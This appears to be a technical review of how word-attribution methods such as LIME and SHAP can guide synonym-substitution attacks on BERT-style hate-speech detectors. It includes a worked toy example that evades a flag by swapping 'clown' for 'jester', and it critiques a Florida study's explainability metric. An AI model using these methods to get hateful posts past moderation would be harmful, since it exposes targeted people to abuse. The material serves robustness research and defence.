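# Using explainability methods to design adversarial attacks on hate-speech detection models

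## Hate-speech detectors, word attributions and text attacks

A hate-speech detector is a classifier that scores a text for hatefulness and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. Such software is useful to social media platforms because moderation by hand is slow, expensive and hard on the moderators, as Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer point out in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024). Many detectors are neural networks. Researchers often retrain the language model BERT for the job. Its basic version has about 110 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from them why one post scored high and another low.

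Explainability methods try to show why a model made a decision. For text, they usually do this with feature attribution, which gives each word a number for how much it pushed the model towards its decision on that text. Researchers developed attributions to help people check models, but the same numbers also help someone who wants to keep a hateful post up, because they show which words are worth changing. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered to change the model's decision without changing what the text means to a reader.

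### From a post to a flag

A detector learns from posts that people have labelled as hateful or not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores roughly match the labels. The model can then give any new post a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets the threshold separately.

All of this fits into a detector small enough to work out by hand. It has weights for two words only, 1.5 for "useless" and 2.0 for "clown", and a starting value of −2:

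$$\text{score}=\text{logistic}(-2+1.5\,[\text{useless}]+2.0\,[\text{clown}]),\qquad \text{logistic}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Each bracket is 1 if the word is in the post and 0 if it isn't. The post "you are a useless clown" scores logistic(1.5) = 0.82, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. An empty post scores 0.12. Real detectors also respond to word order and context, but the calculations that follow work the same way for them.

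Even this detector both misses hate speech and flags harmless remarks. "Nobody wants your kind here" contains neither word, so it scores 0.12 and stays up. "The clown at the party was great" scores exactly 0.50, which gets its author flagged. No threshold can separate this remark from "you clown" used as an insult, because both score 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would let both through.

A single accuracy figure can hide how many hateful posts a detector misses. Böck and colleagues trained a BERT model on replies to hateful tweets, of which 1,290 were counter speech (replies that push back against hate) and 223 supported the hate. The model reached 86.2% accuracy on its test set, but a model that labelled every reply counter speech would be right on about 85% of the whole collection and find none of the hateful replies. The trained model's recall, the share of a class that it finds,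 averaged only 0.64 over the two classes, compared with 0.50 for a model that always predicts counter speech. Wrong flags also do harm, because some counter speech is itself angry, and a detector that relies on angry words may well flag the person answering the hate.

### Deletion importance

The simplest attribution is to take a word out and see what happens. Deletion importance is the fall in the model's score when one word goes:

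$$I(w)=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }w)$$

Here f is the model's score and x is the text. Removing "clown" lowers the example's score from 0.82 to 0.38, so the importance of "clown" is 0.44. Removing "useless" instead lowers the score to 0.50, so its importance is 0.32. The words "you", "are" and "a" have zero importance. The method takes one model query for each word, plus one for the full text.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built an attack called TextFooler that uses a slightly different version of this measure. If deleting a word changes the model's label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the fall in the old label's score. With two labels whose scores sum to 1, that doubles the number. "Clown" would get 0.88, while "useless" would stay at 0.32, because deleting it leaves the post at exactly 0.50, which is still flagged. This ranks words whose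 deletion alone changes the label at the top of the list.

Deletion is known to understate a word's importance when other words in the post have a similar effect. Suppose both insults had a weight of 5.0. The post would then score 0.9997, and deleting either insult would still leave 0.95, so each would seem to contribute only 0.05. Böck and colleagues suggest this redundancy as one reason why deletions moved their own models less than they had expected, since in a comment with several swearwords, the remaining ones keep the score high after one is deleted.

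### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It takes out many combinations of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. The program makes altered copies of the text by keeping a random selection of its words, sends each copy to the classifier, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. It then looks for the linear model g that best reproduces the classifier's answers:

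$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

In this formula, z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words it kept. D is a distance (for text, the cosine distance), and the width σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as that distance grows. Ω penalises complicated explanations; for text, it rules out any with more than K words. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

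Suppose LIME drew just four copies of the clown post: the whole text, the text without "useless", without "clown", and without either. The detector scores them 0.82, 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12. With a width of 0.25 the copies get weights of 1, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.44, and the best fit is

$$g=0.10+0.29\,[\text{useless}]+0.42\,[\text{clown}]$$

With both words present, g is 0.81, slightly below the true value of 0.82, because a straight line cannot match the logistic curve exactly.

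LIME uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could use this explanation to fix the classifier, but an attacker could use it to learn that a meaningless header word sways the decision. A Florida group has since used LIME against three hate-speech detectors.

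A real run draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same post can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise because copies very different from the post count for little. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Zia and Malik's *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) studies explanations for hate and offensive-language classifiers in four right-to-left languages. It still describes instability across repeated runs as documented, and it calls LIME and SHAP the two most widely adopted methods of their kind.

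### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows its answer from game theory. The Shapley value is an old rule for splitting a payoff among players who earned it together, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the inputs of a model. A word's value is the average change in the score when the word joins a group of the other words:

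$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all words in the text, S is any set of those words that excludes word i, and f(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in F in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Only two words in the clown post change the score, so two orderings are enough. Adding "clown" before "useless" raises the score by 0.38, from 0.12 to 0.50, and adding it after raises the score by 0.44, from 0.38 to 0.82, for an average of 0.41. "Useless" adds 0.26 when it comes first and 0.32 when it comes last, for an average of 0.29. The two averages sum to 0.70, exactly the rise from the empty post's 0.12 to the full post's 0.82. Averaging also removes the redundancy problem. With two weights of 5.0, each insult gets 0.44,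 because the average includes the case in which the other insult is missing.

Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties. The first, local accuracy, is that the words' values add up correctly. The second is that an absent word gets no credit. The third, consistency, is that a word's value does not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other words are. They proved that, among methods that add up one number per word, only Shapley values have all three properties.

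*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof leaves open how to score a text when some of its words are absent, and that this choice has consequences. The clown example deletes the absent words and starts from the score of an empty text, a baseline that *The Explanation Game* (2019) also gives as an example for sentiment classifiers. Lundberg and Lee instead define the score as the model's expected output given the words that remain. Two people who report SHAP values for the same post may therefore have computed different quantities.

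Then there is the cost. A post of five words has 32 possible subsets, and one of thirty words has over a billion. Lundberg and Lee's way round this, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with different weights for the copies:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

M is the number of words in the text, and |z′| is the number a copy keeps. For a five-word post, a copy that keeps one or four words counts three times as much as a copy that keeps two or three. LIME's own weights favour copies close to the full text. Lundberg and Lee object that these weights were chosen by rule of thumb, so the results can violate local accuracy or consistency. The 0.81 in the LIME example is a small case of this.

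### Gradients

Someone who has the model itself can compute attributions without the altered copies. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and they can use calculus to find the slope of the score with respect to each number. A common attribution method multiplies the slope by the input. In the clown detector, the slope for a word is score × (1 − score) × weight, which gives 0.30 for "clown" and 0.22 for "useless".

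Slopes vanish when a model is already sure. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit for a rise that it alone produced. The detector with two weights of 5.0 behaves in much the same way, and each insult would get about 0.002.

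Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be all-zero embeddings. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline, as Shapley values do. Computing them reportedly takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

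| Method | "clown" | "useless" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion importance | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| LIME (four copies) | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The methods give different numbers but the same order, which is mostly what an attacker needs. On real detectors, the methods agree less. Böck and colleagues took 535 YouTube comments and 55 tweets and deleted, one at a time, the four word pieces that each method ranked highest. Deleting LIME's top pieces lowered the score most clearly, while deleting those chosen by integrated gradients sometimes raised it. On the tweets, the median correlation between a piece's attribution and the change in score was −0.54 for LIME and −0.16 for integrated gradients; a good method should give a strongly negative correlation. The sample is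 small, and an earlier study of sentiment classifiers, which they cite, put integrated gradients ahead. The median change in score was close to zero for all the methods, so changing a word with a high attribution may have little effect.

### From a ranking to an attack

An attacker who can replace any word has too many possible texts to try them all. With T substitutes for each of W words, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts, or about 345 million for five words with 50 substitutes each. An importance-guided attack tries far fewer. It ranks the words, then tries replacements for one word at a time, from the most important down, until the label changes. The clown post would need 6 queries for the ranking and at most 250 for the replacements.

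The attacker replaces "clown" first. The detector has no weight for "jester" or "surgeon", so either word would lower the score to 0.38 and remove the flag. "You are a useless jester" is still roughly the same insult, but "surgeon" makes it a different one, so every such attack needs a limit on how much the meaning can change. If the attacker had started by changing "useless" to "hopeless", the score would have fallen only to 0.50, and the attacker would have had to replace a second word as well.

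TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, enforces the limit with several filters. After ranking the words by deletion, it drops stop words such as "the". For each remaining word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and measures how similar each altered sentence is to the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. If any surviving candidates flip the label, the attack takes the one closest in meaning. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

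On short movie reviews, this attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. Human judges gave the original and altered reviews the same label 92% of the time, in a sample of 100 from an attack on a different network. None of the test sets contained hate speech. In fake-news detection, the attack easily got the model to classify real articles as fake, but getting it to classify fake articles as real was much harder. A success rate that combines both directions may therefore be a poor guide to how often the attack would get hate speech past a detector.

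### TextAttack and the usual measures

Much of this research uses TextAttack, an open-source Python library that splits any attack into four parts. The goal function defines success, such as a score below 0.5. The constraints define which altered texts are acceptable. The transformation produces candidate changes, such as synonyms or typing errors. The search method determines which changes to try and in what order, and can use word importance to do so. A researcher can swap one part and keep the other three.

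The TextAttack library's guide, *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, gives an example using 200 movie reviews. The program skipped 43 reviews because the model misclassified them before any attack. Of the other 157, the attack succeeded on 128 and failed on 29. The attack success rate excludes the skipped reviews, so it is 128/157, or 81.5%. Accuracy was 157/200, or 78.5%, before the attack and 29/200, or 14.5%, under attack. Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy before it gives a robustness ratio of 0.18.

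Besides the success rate, studies usually report the share of words changed, the similarity of meaning and the number of queries. The first two indicate how much of the original text survives, and the third indicates how much effort the attack took. These figures have to be read together, because relaxing the limit on one improves another. When Jin and colleagues dropped their similarity check, BERT's accuracy under attack on the movie reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.58.

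Automatic similarity scores only roughly approximate a reader's judgement, and they are less reliable for hate speech than for movie reviews. If a replacement makes an insult inoffensive, the detector is right to let the post through, and counting that as a successful attack overstates the danger.

### What the ranking is worth

Jin and colleagues' attack was much less effective without its ranking of important words. When they chose words at random instead, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% rather than 11.5% on movie reviews, and 80.8% rather than 12.5% on news topics.

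Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, got very different results using TextAttack. They attacked BERT and an older kind of network on two sets of reviews and a set of sentence pairs, with three sources of synonyms. In 12 of the 15 comparisons they report in full, the success rate from going through the words in random order was within five percentage points of the rate from ranking them by deletion importance. The largest gap was on long Yelp reviews, where random order succeeded 72.3% of the time and deletion importance 91.9%.

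The two results are consistent because the experiments held different things fixed. Jin and colleagues kept the share of changed words the same, so a random attack used its few changes on words that didn't matter. Yoo and colleagues let the random attack continue until it had tried every word, and it usually succeeded but altered more of the text. On the Yelp reviews with BERT as the target, random order changed between 7.5% and 11.2% of the words, depending on the source of synonyms, and deletion order changed between 5.1% and 9.4%. Ranking the words therefore mainly reduces how much of the text is changed, which matters to someone who wants readers to get the original message.

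Ranking words by deletion doesn't always save queries, since the ranking itself takes one query per word. With one source of synonyms, successful attacks on the Yelp reviews took 189 queries on average in deletion order and 61 in random order. The source of synonyms also mattered more than the order in which words were replaced. On short movie reviews, the deletion-ranked attack on BERT succeeded 17.0% of the time with the strictest source and 54.0% with WordNet, a dictionary-like database. Success rates from studies with different replacement rules are not really comparable.

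### What the attacker can see

These attacks depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access, including to the model's parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Some black-box attackers can see the model's confidence scores (score access), while others see only its decision (label-only access).

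Computing gradients requires access to the full model, while deletion importance, LIME and SHAP can all work from its scores. An attacker who has only the scores loses little. Yoo and colleagues found that rankings made by deleting or masking words matched or beat a gradient ranking in 12 of 15 comparisons. The gradient ranking does need fewer queries, 55 instead of 189 in the Yelp example above.

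Losing the score is a much bigger problem for the attacker. With labels only, deleting "clown" removes the flag, but deleting "useless" leaves it in place, just as deleting "you" does. In a longer post with several insults, deleting any single word may change nothing, which makes every word look equally unimportant. The attacker can instead delete several words at a time, as LIME already does. LIME's formula also works with a yes or no in place of a score, and an attack called LimeAttack builds on this.

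The other option is to use a substitute model, which the attacker controls and studies in place of the target, hoping that texts that fool the substitute will also fool the target. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving texts that had fooled one model to two others. The other models still classified 75% to 90% of the long film reviews correctly, but only 49% to 68% of the short sentence pairs. Most hateful posts are closer in length to the sentence pairs, but the task there was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so these figures are at best a hint of how well a substitute would work against a hate-speech detector.

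## The Florida study of LIME and three hate-speech detectors

Jin et al. and Yoo et al. tested their attacks on reviews, news items and sentence pairs. *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience* (Kumbam, Syed et al., 2023) applies the same kind of attack to hate-speech detection. Five of its six authors work at the University of Florida and the sixth at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. They trained three neural detectors, used LIME to find which words influenced individual decisions, attacked the detectors by replacing words with synonyms, and ran LIME again on the altered posts.

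They concluded that explainability and robustness trade off against each other. Moderators need to see why a detector flagged a post, but if the detectors that give the clearest reasons are also the easiest to fool, platforms have to give up some robustness to get those reasons. The evidence for the trade-off is weak, though, mainly because the study's measure of explainability is reversed, rating less explainable detectors as more explainable.

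Kumbam and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on 29 May 2023. A conference version with the same title, by Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2025), was published on 7 June 2025 in the proceedings of the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (pages 1038 to 1050). Its abstract mentions "novel metrics based on explainability-driven adversarial attacks" but doesn't define them. The accuracy figures, the definitions and the LIME examples come from the preprint, so objections to the preprint's measures may not apply to the published ones.

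### The detectors and the attack

The three detectors work in quite different ways. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary along. A CNN (convolutional neural network) looks for telling patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. Kumbam and colleagues also trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, as a baseline. They used two datasets, one with three classes and one with two. The accuracies before any attack were:

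| Detector | Three-class set | Binary set |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| CNN | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On the binary set, the three models are almost equally accurate. On the three-class set, DistilBERT leads by three or four points, and the CNN is slightly ahead of the LSTM. As with Böck and colleagues' detector, accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the hateful posts each model found.

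For each post, LIME returned a list of words with their scores. The researchers then used TextAttack to replace words with synonyms, and compared LIME's list for the altered post with its list for the original. The texts were under 100 characters, or roughly twenty words at most, so the results may not carry over to longer posts with several insults.

The preprint doesn't name the attack recipe, which is the combination of word ranking, synonym source and similarity checks. This is a serious gap, because the recipe can matter more than the model. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) ran several attacks on the same BERT model for short film reviews. TextFooler succeeded on 91.6% of the reviews, while their own attack, A2T, which checks meaning more strictly, succeeded on 20.9%.

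The preprint also doesn't report how many texts the authors attacked. If there were 100 for each detector and the attack succeeded on half of them, the 95% margin of error on each success rate would be about ten percentage points. A ten-point difference between two detectors could then be due to chance.

### Three measures

Kumbam and colleagues define a Degree of Explainability, a robustness score and an Attack Resilience score that combines the two. The Degree of Explainability starts from LIME's scores for a text, s₁ to sₙ, and takes the share of them that lie above their standard deviation σ:

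$$\text{DoE}=\frac{\#\{i:\ s_i>\sigma\}}{n}$$

The authors take a high value to mean that a few words clearly drive the decision, so a person can easily see the reason for it.

Robustness is the usual robustness ratio, accuracy under attack divided by accuracy before it. Attack Resilience is robustness divided by the Degree of Explainability:

$$\text{Attack Resilience}=\frac{\text{robustness}}{\text{DoE}}$$

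DistilBERT was the most robust, followed by the LSTM and then the CNN. The preprint shows these results in charts, without the underlying values. The authors interpret the results as a trade-off in which more explainable detectors are less robust.

### What the Degree of Explainability measures

Suppose LIME gives one word in a ten-word post a score of 0.90 and the other nine 0.01 each. This explanation is about as clear as possible, since one word accounts for nearly all of the total. But only that word's score exceeds the standard deviation of 0.27, so the Degree of Explainability is 0.1, the lowest value that a ten-word list of positive scores is likely to get.

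One of the preprint's own examples shows the opposite extreme. After the attack, LIME scored the words 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05, so no word stands out or matters much. But all four scores exceed their standard deviation of about 0.004, which makes the Degree of Explainability 1.0, the highest possible value.

Other cases give similar results. Suppose k of the n words share the credit equally and the rest get none. The standard deviation is then at most half the score of each of the k words, so all k exceed it and the Degree of Explainability equals k/n, the share of words that the decision depends on. In this simple case, the measure is high when the decision depends on many words and low when it depends on a few, which is the reverse of the paper's interpretation.

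The clown detector shows how this affects a comparison before and after an attack. In "you are a useless clown", LIME gives "clown" a score of 0.42, "useless" 0.29 and the other three words zero. Two of the five scores are above the standard deviation of 0.18, so the measure is 0.4. After the attacker changes "clown" to "jester", only "useless" has any effect, with a score of 0.26. This one-word explanation is simpler, but the measure falls to 0.2.

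Other researchers have a measure that runs the right way. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G=1-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{(k)}}{\sum_j s_{(j)}}\left(n-k+\tfrac12\right)$$

The index is 0 when every word has the same score and approaches 1 when one word in a long text has all of it. On the four lists above, the two measures put the texts in exactly opposite orders at the extremes, and they move in opposite directions when the attacker changes the clown post:

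| LIME scores | Degree of Explainability | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and nine of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Clown post before the attack | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Clown post after the attack | 0.2 | 0.80 |

Inverting the Degree of Explainability would not be enough to fix it, because the measure also depends on how many words LIME's user allows in the list. If the list for the clown post includes only "clown" and "useless", both exceed the standard deviation of 0.065 and the value rises from 0.4 to 1.0, although neither the post nor the detector has changed. The value also depends on the post's length. A single decisive word gives 0.2 in a five-word post and 0.05 in a twenty-word one.

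The overall size of the scores does not affect the measure, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, and the same words exceed it. Four words with scores around 0.4 would get the same 1.0 as the preprint's four words around 0.04, even though the first four account for most of a decision and the preprint's four for very little. Negative scores, which LIME gives to words that push the model away from the label, also cause problems. The scores −0.50, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 have a standard deviation of 0.26, which none of them exceeds, so the measure is zero unless the researcher uses absolute values.

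If the detectors with a higher Degree of Explainability really were less robust, correcting the measure reverses the conclusion. The detectors that spread their decisions over many words would be easier to attack than the one that relies on a few. This is at least as plausible as the original claim, and studies of adversarial training give it some support.

### A trade-off built into a ratio

Attack Resilience divides robustness by the Degree of Explainability, so for the same robustness, a higher Degree of Explainability gives a lower resilience. If two detectors each keep 60% of their accuracy under attack and have Degrees of Explainability of 0.2 and 0.4, their resilience is 3.0 and 1.5. On the paper's interpretation, the more explainable detector is half as resilient, although both lost the same proportion of their accuracy. The score would therefore show a trade-off between robustness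 and explainability even if the two were unrelated.

The preprint then plots the inverse ratio, the Degree of Explainability divided by robustness. The two detectors in the example would get 0.33 and 0.67. A taller bar therefore means a less resilient detector, the opposite of what the definition suggests.

It would be better to report the two quantities separately than as a single ratio, because an operator has to see the tradeoff to decide how much robustness to give up for a clearer explanation.

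### Three detectors that differ in too many ways

Even with a sound measure, three detectors are too few to establish a trade-off between explainability and robustness. Three detectors can be ranked in six orders, so if the two properties were unrelated, their rankings would still be exact opposites one time in six.

The detectors also differ in more than their explanations. DistilBERT learns from a large body of ordinary text before it is trained on hate speech. Many words appear in similar contexts in that text, which should help the model treat a word and its synonym alike. A synonym attack works only when the model treats them differently, so there is good reason to expect DistilBERT to be the most robust of the three, whatever LIME's explanations show. The three networks also differ in size and in how they handle word order. Any of these differences could affect robustness, and the study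 can't separate their effects.

The argument for a trade-off is still reasonable. If a decision depends on one or two words and LIME reveals them, an attacker needs to change only those. The clown detector is easy to fool this way because one replacement removes the flag. When a decision depends a little on every word, the attacker has to change much more of the text, and readers may notice.

But the argument is incomplete, because an attack also depends on the replacement word. Suppose the developer adds a weight of 2.0 for "jester" to the clown detector. LIME's explanation of the original post stays the same, because LIME only removes words. "You are a useless jester" now scores 0.82, the same as the original, so it is still flagged. The attack works on one version of the detector and fails on the other, even though LIME's explanation of the post is identical for both. An attacker needs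 a word that readers still take as an insult and the detector doesn't recognise. LIME can show which word to replace, but not whether a suitable replacement exists.

### Did LIME choose the words?

The study's title refers to attacks designed with explanations, but it is unclear from the preprint whether LIME determined which words to change. TextAttack's ready-made attacks include their own step for ranking words. TextFooler ranks them by deletion, and Yoo and Qi list another attack, BAE, as using the same method. If Kumbam and colleagues ran one of these attacks unmodified, LIME had no effect on which words it changed. They may instead have replaced the attack's ranking with LIME's.

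The preprint shows that synonym attacks can fool hate-speech detectors and that LIME's explanations change when they do. It doesn't show that LIME improved the attacks, because it doesn't compare the same attack run once in LIME's order and once in deletion order. LimeAttack's developers have since made that comparison on other kinds of text.

The preprint's printed examples add to the doubt. In one, the attack changes other words but leaves the insult in place, and the insult doesn't appear in LIME's list either. The detector may have been relying on the other words, as Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". In that case LIME found a real weakness, and one useful to an attacker, since the insult stays fully readable. Or LIME's list may have missed a word that mattered. Deleting the insult and checking the score, which takes a single query, would have shown which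 explanation was right.

One of the preprint's examples is also hard to interpret. Its label changes from 1 to 0, with 34% beside the new label. If that is the detector's confidence, it can't come from a detector with two classes, where the winning label always has at least 50%. It could come from the three-class set, but there label 0 means hate speech, so the attack would have moved the post into the hateful class, the opposite of what someone trying to evade a detector wants. As with Jin and colleagues' fake-news attack, a success rate that counts label changes in both directions is a poor measure of evasion.

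Comparing LIME's lists before and after an attack is also unreliable because LIME's scores can change a good deal even when the prediction doesn't. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched for small word swaps that would change a model's explanation but not its label. They attacked LIME and integrated gradients on three language models and two datasets. With fewer than 10% of the words changed on average, the rank correlation between the explanations before and after fell by over 20%. A new list of important words after a successful attack is therefore only weak evidence about why the attack succeeded. The Florida team could have tested for this by running LIME on posts with the same number of harmless swaps and measuring how much the lists changed.

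### Robust models with clearer attributions

Work on images suggests that more robust models are often more explainable too. Saliency maps colour each pixel by how much the model's score changes when that pixel changes slightly. These maps look like noise for ordinary networks but tend to show the object's outline for networks that resist attacks.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, worked out why. They define a model's robustness at an input x as the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and its alignment as how closely the saliency map matches the input:

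$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

Ψ is the model's raw score and ∇Ψ is its gradient. For a linear classifier with no bias term, the distance and the alignment are equal, so a more robust classifier of this kind must have a map that looks more like its input.

A starting value weakens the link between the alignment and the distance to the nearest point where the flag disappears. The clown detector has a starting value of −2, a raw score of 1.5 for the full post and a slope of length 2.5. The distance is therefore 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, while the alignment is 3.5/2.5, or 1.4. Without the starting value, both would be 1.4. Neural networks are also nonlinear, which weakens the link further.

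Etmann and colleagues therefore tested it on 16 networks trained on handwritten digits. The networks had the same design and differed only in the strength of a penalty on steep slopes. They did the same with a standard network for photographs, and attacked each model 1,000 times. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, though it levelled off on the digits. For individual photographs, they found no visible correlation between the two. So although a more robust model tends to have clearer maps, a clear map for one image doesn't mean that image is hard to attack. If the same is true of text, moderators can't tell from a single post's explanation whether an attacker could get a similar post past the detector.

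Chalasani and colleagues looked at adversarial training, the usual defence, which trains a model on altered inputs with their correct labels. They found that it makes attributions sparser, with more of the total on a few features. Their explanation for simple models is easy to follow. Suppose an attacker can shift every input feature by up to ε. In a linear model, the worst such shift lowers the margin for the correct label by

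$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_d|)$$

where the w's are the feature weights. Each unit of weight costs the model ε, so a weight is worth having only if the feature is associated with the label more strongly than that. With ε at 0.1, a feature with a strength of 0.5 keeps its weight, while training pushes the weight of one with a strength of 0.05 towards zero. Ordinary training would have kept some weight on both. The weak features drop out of the model and so out of its explanations.

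They also proved that, for this class of models, adversarial training has the same objective as ordinary training with an added penalty. The penalty applies to explanations that change a lot when the input changes a little. Training these models for stable explanations is therefore equivalent to training them for robustness, so there is no trade-off between the two.

The effect on sparseness also appeared in deep image networks, which the proofs don't cover. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised the average Gini index by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 points. On Spambase, a table of features of spam and ordinary e-mails and the closest dataset to text in the study, the index rose by 0.17 and accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

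A common penalty on large weights did nearly as well on Spambase, adding 0.15 to the index for a loss of only 0.1 points. So a model can get sparse explanations without adversarial training, and these results don't prove that making explanations sparser makes a model robust. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives some evidence of such a link for images. It used saliency maps during training to mimic adversarial training, which improved robustness, and finer maps improved it more.

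These results all rely on small numerical changes. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but can only replace a word like "clown" with another word. The image results make a general trade-off unlikely, but a claim about hate-speech detectors needs to be tested on text.

### Adversarial training on text

Yoo and Qi ran a test of this kind on reviews. They took BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a different training procedure, and trained each with and without adversarial examples. They then attacked 1,000 texts per dataset and measured how well LIME explained each model. For this they deleted LIME's top word, then its top two, and so on up to ten, and averaged the fall in the model's confidence. A larger fall means that LIME had picked words that the model really used. The results for long film reviews were:

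| Model and training | A2T attack success | TextFooler success | Average fall, LIME's top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 42.9% | 85.0% | 7.78 |
| BERT, adversarial | 12.7% | 66.0% | 10.74 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 34.3% | 95.2% | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial | 12.4% | 82.4% | 0.43 |

For both models, adversarial training made the attacks less successful and LIME's explanations more faithful. The combination is a little surprising, because a larger fall means that the model's decision depends more on LIME's top words, which should help an attacker who targets them.

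The Florida preprint compares different kinds of network without naming the attack it used, but the conclusion of such a comparison can depend on the attack, as it does for BERT and RoBERTa. LIME's explanations are far worse for RoBERTa than for BERT. RoBERTa resists the A2T attack better, so a researcher who used only that attack would find a trade-off between explainability and robustness. TextFooler fools RoBERTa more often than BERT, so a researcher who used only TextFooler would conclude that the less explainable model is also less robust.

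The evidence against a trade-off is not very strong. Adversarial training raised BERT's average fall only from 33.43 to 34.25 on short film reviews and from 12.78 to 13.18 on Yelp reviews. TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against the adversarially trained BERT on Yelp, at 57.9% compared with 55.9%. When Yoo and Qi instead trained BERT on a version of their attack in which another language model proposes the replacements, that attack's success on Yelp dropped from 47.1% to 27.9%, but the average fall also dropped, from 12.78 to 11.14, which is a small trade-off.

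The measure also seems unstable. On short film reviews, training BERT on paraphrases made by machine translation reduced the average fall from 33.43 to 0.39, while A2T's success rate barely changed, from 20.9% to 19.2%. If a routine change in the training data can shift the measure that much, differences of a point or two between models are weak evidence. The 2.96-point gain on long film reviews is better evidence, but it is one result on one kind of text.

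Chen and Ji (2022) argue in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* that ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to label an altered text correctly, but the model may do so for a different reason than before the alteration. In one of their examples, a model labels a film review positive because of the word "clever". When a synonym replaces that word, the model still gives the right label, but because of "cinema", which has nothing to do with whether the review is favourable. A later attack on a negative review exploits this and causes the model to mislabel it.

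Their remedy gives every word in the vocabulary an importance φ between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies each word's embedding by it. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\sum|\phi_w-\phi_{w'}|$$

The first term penalises wrong labels on original and altered texts, and also encourages the detector to rely on a few important words. The second adds up the differences in importance between each replaced word w and its substitute w′, and γ controls how much these differences count. If an attack during training had swapped "clown" for "jester", this term would make the importance of the two words more similar, much as the extra weight did for the clown detector.

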